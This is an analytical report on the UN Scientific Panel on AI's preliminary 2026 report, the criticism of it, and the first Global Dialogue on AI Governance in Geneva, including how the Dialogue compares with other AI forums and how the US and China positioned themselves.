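At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, as co-chairs. On 19 June the two explained the Panel's working methods to the Assembly, according to the machine-generated record in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members had split into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from AI science to child safety. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their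 meetings. In April they met in Madrid for three days and formed a small editorial group for urgent decisions. They did the rest of the work in more than 60 online meetings.

The report came out on 1 July, four months after the first meeting. The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for that month, but the members called theirs preliminary. The first full report is due for the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

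### How one finding reached the report

In the executive summary of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) discusses AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It cites "one study" which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. That is a wide range, since task length would grow a little more than threefold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

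METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the study at NeurIPS, a large peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Its researchers rate each task by how long it takes a human expert, then test which tasks an AI agent can complete alone. The Panel adapted its chart of the trend from Epoch AI, another research group. In that chart, the doubling time falls from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024.

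The chart appears in the chapter on AI science, so the AI science working group probably drafted it. Members of other groups could comment, and the Panel reached "broad consensus" on the whole report. The members do not describe any review by outside scientists. They present the report as a foundation for wider consultation, and Bengio told the Assembly that they might set up a way to consult experts beyond the Panel. But in the press release by the United Nations (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, described the realities in the report as "independently verified".

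At the IPCC, outside scientists and governments would have reviewed the finding in draft. Because it is in the summary, delegates from 195 governments would also have had to approve its wording. Reviewers would probably have asked how reliably agents complete the tasks. METR's headline measure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but neither the executive summary nor the chart's caption mentions this, so a reader could easily take "can accomplish" to mean "can accomplish reliably".

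On the other hand, the IPCC's timetable would have made the finding useless. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in the six years before the next assessment. Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. By the Panel's figures, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

The executive summary also contains slips that outside reviewers might have caught:

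- It credits automated chemistry laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. In the main text, the tenfold gain is in data throughput, which is the amount of data the laboratories produce and not the number of materials they discover.
- It describes over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 as new compared with 1945. The main text gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940.

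Neither error changes the report's main conclusions, but many officials will read only the summary. A few weeks of outside scientific review would fit within a yearly cycle and would not require government approval of the text.

### Criticism of the report

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not shown that it was independent. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended such a panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

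Their strongest point concerns funding and conflicts of interest. The Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with technology wealth. It did not publish the amounts, any conditions, or its members' declarations of interest. The IPCC also keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a similar committee. They stress that they have no evidence of capture. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

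Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the Panel's findings. On paper they cannot, because the resolution gives them no right of approval. The UN also says the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The secretariat is a more reasonable concern. According to Oweke, governments did not want to entrust it to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, yet that office coordinates it and handles its fundraising and communications. The three people who helped with drafting work for the UN University and report to the Panel on substance.

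Another criticism is that the report hides disagreement among its members. It does include conflicting studies. On employment, for example, American data show losses among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. But readers cannot tell which findings the members disputed. Ressa acknowledged part of this problem in June, when she told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center". She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Carnegie had feared a similar dilution.

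Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests but then uses evidence from developers and groups close to them. Their example of the doubling time is weak, because METR does not build the models it tests. The Panel's account of AI and cybersecurity is a better example, because it draws heavily on what Anthropic published about its own Mythos model. Some of the evidence there does come from a user of the model, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

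The critics are less convincing on the choice of topics. They argue that catastrophic risk crowds out the everyday harms of existing systems, but the members devote whole sections to unequal access, disinformation and human rights. In one example, machine translation of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". The critics also accuse the Panel of treating existing laws as inadequate, although its members write that "most instruments needed already exist".

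The Panel's members sometimes come close to recommending policy, a problem that Tucker and colleagues do not raise. The members write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers. Governments at the IPCC could strike out such sentences, but at the Panel only the members decide what counts as non-prescriptive.

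The Panel does not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Resolution 79/325 requires voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and does not prevent the UN from also publishing the amounts and the members' declarations.

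## What the Dialogue can deliver

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year. The UN General Assembly set it up so that governments and stakeholders could discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. The Assembly also wanted the discussions to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and narrow the digital divides between and within countries. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel covers military AI.

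### How the Dialogue works

The Assembly listed seven topics, which the co-chairs grouped into four thematic discussions for the first session:

- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- gaps in capacity, together with open-source software, open data and open AI models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of countries' approaches to governance
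- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight

The list is not exhaustive, and the co-chairs choose the main topics each year. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs also write a summary, which is the only output the rules require from every session.

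Each session includes a plenary with a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. Sessions alternate between Geneva and New York, and each takes place alongside another UN event. Donors may pay for people from developing countries to attend, but the Dialogue has no budget of its own. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for the first session, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will do so for the second.

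The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, during the week when world leaders gather for the General Assembly. The first full session followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

### What follows from a summary

At the Dialogue, participants state their views and two ambassadors describe what they heard. In a negotiation, by contrast, governments bargain over a text until they can adopt it, and can then hold each other to the wording. Regulators have even stronger powers, and the European Commission, for example, can demand documents from AI companies under EU law and fine them.

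Under its rules, the Dialogue makes no decisions, but people have often expected more of it. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed that the process produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". Before the session, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador spoke of aiming for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. In Geneva, India's minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

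As with the Panel's reports, no government can strike a sentence from the summary. But readers have to trust the co-chairs' judgement of where governments agree. The first summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
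2. Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The third area is open to dispute. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, compares the written statements and concludes that a human rights approach "divides jurisdictions". The statement of the G77 and China does not mention human rights, and neither do those of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law.

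But leaving a subject out of a three-minute speech does not mean opposing it. Japan, for example, does not oppose human rights. Uruguay's representative delivered the G77 statement, and G77 members India and Indonesia endorsed human rights when they spoke for themselves. The co-chairs could reasonably report agreement on the principle, but they could not show that governments agree on what it requires. Nobody had to find out whether they do, because no government had to sign anything.

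### How it compares with other forums

| Forum | Who attends | Who sets the agenda | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dialogue | All UN members, and stakeholders whose registration the UN accepts | Two ambassadors, within the Assembly's mandate | Co-chairs' summary |
| Internet Governance Forum | Anyone who registers | An advisory group of governments, companies, civil society and technical experts | Non-binding messages and session reports |
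| AI for Good summit | Governments, companies, researchers and UN agencies | ITU, with partner agencies | Workshops, work on technical standards, partnerships |
| AI summits since Bletchley | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | The host government | Declarations that governments may sign, and company pledges |

The Dialogue most resembles the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting since 2006, because neither involves negotiation. Stakeholders, who help plan the Forum's programme, have more control there. The UN invited both states and stakeholders to apply to co-chair the Dialogue's thematic discussions, but ambassadors ran the overall session. Entry to the Dialogue was also more selective. A participant's account in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* describes a closed meeting whose delegates had been reviewed in advance.

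The AI summits started with a much smaller group. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. Later hosts included more participants. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

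The host of a summit can invite the companies that build the most advanced AI systems and press them for promises, but it can also leave out most of the world. Those who attend may still disagree, even if the summit produces a signed declaration. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the one in Paris, though their refusal showed the public where they stood, which the Dialogue's summary cannot do.

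### Teleanu's question about duplication

When people complained in May 2024 that the Compact would duplicate existing work, Teleanu asked them to say exactly where. AI for Good is now a good answer. In July 2025, a year before the first Dialogue, ITU held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva with 53 UN entities. It drew more than ten thousand stakeholders from around 170 countries, as its co-chairs wrote in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). Its output was also a statement by two co-chairs, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggested as an input to the new Dialogue.

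The Dialogue differs from the other meeting mainly in its General Assembly mandate, which gives it a formal link to the Panel and to the review of the Compact, and gives all UN members equal standing. But much of the discussion at the two meetings could be the same.

Teleanu also worried that small diplomatic missions would struggle to follow so many processes. In 2026 the Dialogue's second day coincided with the start of AI for Good, and the WSIS Forum ran in Geneva all that week. Holding events together saves on travel, but a delegation of two or three people cannot attend every session.

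UN agencies also tend to work separately on AI. At the session, UNESCO's representative reported on a mapping of 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN entities. Only 87, about one in seven, involved more than one entity. This supports the case for a place where agencies and governments can compare their work, though it does not prove that the other initiatives overlap. ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme used the Dialogue to present an expanded online hub of UN AI initiatives, with a page where governments can look for training and fellowships.

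### The first session

The co-chairs, López and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent six months consulting governments and stakeholders and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

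Attendance counts vary widely. At the close, a co-chair cited more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Some registrants presumably stayed away, but that does not explain the lowest figure. Even if 163 is right, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

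The first morning began with speeches and a ten-minute performance involving AI agents and robots. The Panel then presented its preliminary report, and governments and stakeholders gave statements. In the afternoon, the discussions on AI's implications and on capacity ran at the same time, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Discussions on safety and human rights followed the next morning. The final afternoon had more government statements and a "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the AI forums might fit together.

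The government segments included little dialogue. Each country had three minutes to speak, and leaders and groups of countries had five, after which the microphone switched off automatically. The G77's speaker ran out of time during the last of four proposals. The programme set aside three and a half hours for these statements, enough for about 70 countries at three minutes each, or fewer than half of the delegations. Others could submit their statements for the website. In closing, one co-chair hoped there would be more time next year to hear all the speakers.

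### How governments used the Panel's report

The Panel's co-chairs and seven other members presented the report in a slot of about an hour. Bengio left policy recommendations to the participants, telling them "this will be your role to play", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. But he also said he thought the current path was "seriously dangerous".

Governments had received the report only five days earlier, and several emphasized the parts that suited them. The G77 said the report confirmed developing countries' long-standing concerns about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. The EU praised its contribution to evidence-based governance. Luxembourg, Ireland and Lesotho also welcomed it, while the American speaker did not mention it.

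The Panel's warnings about advanced systems had less visible effect. Bengio told governments that no known technique can guarantee that AI will follow human instructions, and one of the four thematic discussions was about safe AI. Yet none of the four areas of convergence is specifically about making advanced systems safe. Governments do not have to respond to the findings that the rules require the Panel to present.

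### The United States and China

The United States had rejected the idea behind the Dialogue well before the session. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* describes how the US position clashed with the initiatives launched at the General Assembly in September 2025. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI", quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By June a State Department official saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

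The United States still took part in Geneva, though at a working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough. She hoped that spreading American AI would lead to "bilateral diplomacy". In the recorded part of her speech, she mentioned neither the UN nor the Dialogue.

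China was much warmer. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" of AI governance and stressed capacity-building, according to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. The Americans also appeal to sovereignty, but to argue against global governance. In New Delhi, they had presented rejecting it as a way to achieve "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

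China supports the UN but is also building an organisation of its own. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Some participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed it as largely for show, since no Western countries and few African ones had joined. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group focused on supply chains for chips and AI. Both powers can therefore pursue their aims elsewhere, and the Dialogue gives them little reason to make concessions to each other.

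### Whether the Dialogue is worth having

The strongest argument for the Dialogue is that developing countries can take part. The G7 and the OECD also work on AI governance, but most developing countries belong to neither. The minister from the Maldives, a country of about half a million people, told the session, "we are not here to be a footnote". Several people in the Brookings discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

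Some evidence suggests that broader participation changes the agenda. The Bletchley summit was about the dangers of advanced AI, while many speakers in Geneva talked about computing power, skills, languages and money. Those concerns dominate the first two areas in the co-chairs' summary. Pakistan and Zimbabwe pressed for a global fund for AI, whose target figure negotiators had dropped from the Compact. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI training and research. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI as the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

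The Dialogue deserves less credit for the attention to children, because G7 leaders had issued a call on protecting minors online three weeks before it opened. At the opening, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test systems for child safety, prevent them from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with human help.

The pledge also shows how little the Dialogue can enforce. Companies may sign it or ignore it, and the Assembly gave nobody at the Dialogue the job of checking what they do. Nobody has the job of checking governments' promises either, and governments don't have to report on them the following year. In the closing speech, the chair challenged participants to come back in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments", implying that such commitments were still missing.

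Civil society groups, companies, academics and officials met in Geneva the day after the session to discuss it. According to the Global Network Initiative, which co-organised the meeting, they wanted more transparency about how the co-chairs shape the agenda and use submissions, and more than a symbolic role for affected communities. The Dialogue received over 1,500 submissions, which shows wide interest but doesn't show that the submissions influenced it.

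Universal membership also makes it harder to agree on anything specific. Joris de Mooij warns in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that it is difficult to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". The first summary supports his warning, because a government could accept all four areas of convergence without changing any law or budget. That was tolerable for a first meeting whose mandate was to talk, but would be a poor result for the second.

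### New York in 2027 and the review of the Compact

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

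Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors. Besides writing a summary, they must hold the consultations on "common understandings" that paragraph 8 of the resolution requires as input to the high-level review of the Compact. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to September 2027 and urges the co-chairs to use the Panel's work to guide the consultations. They also inherit a disagreement about basics, as the first summary records differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

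Time is short as well. López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the Geneva session. At that pace, the New York summary would appear in early July, about two months before the review. The new co-chairs will probably need to start consulting governments well before May. They will also work under a new Secretary-General, because Guterres, who has promoted both bodies for years, leaves office at the end of 2026.

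The Assembly made the Dialogue annual and set no end date, though some participants in the Brookings discussion believed that the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The Assembly set locations for only the first two sessions, and it can reconsider the terms of both the Dialogue and the Panel at the review.
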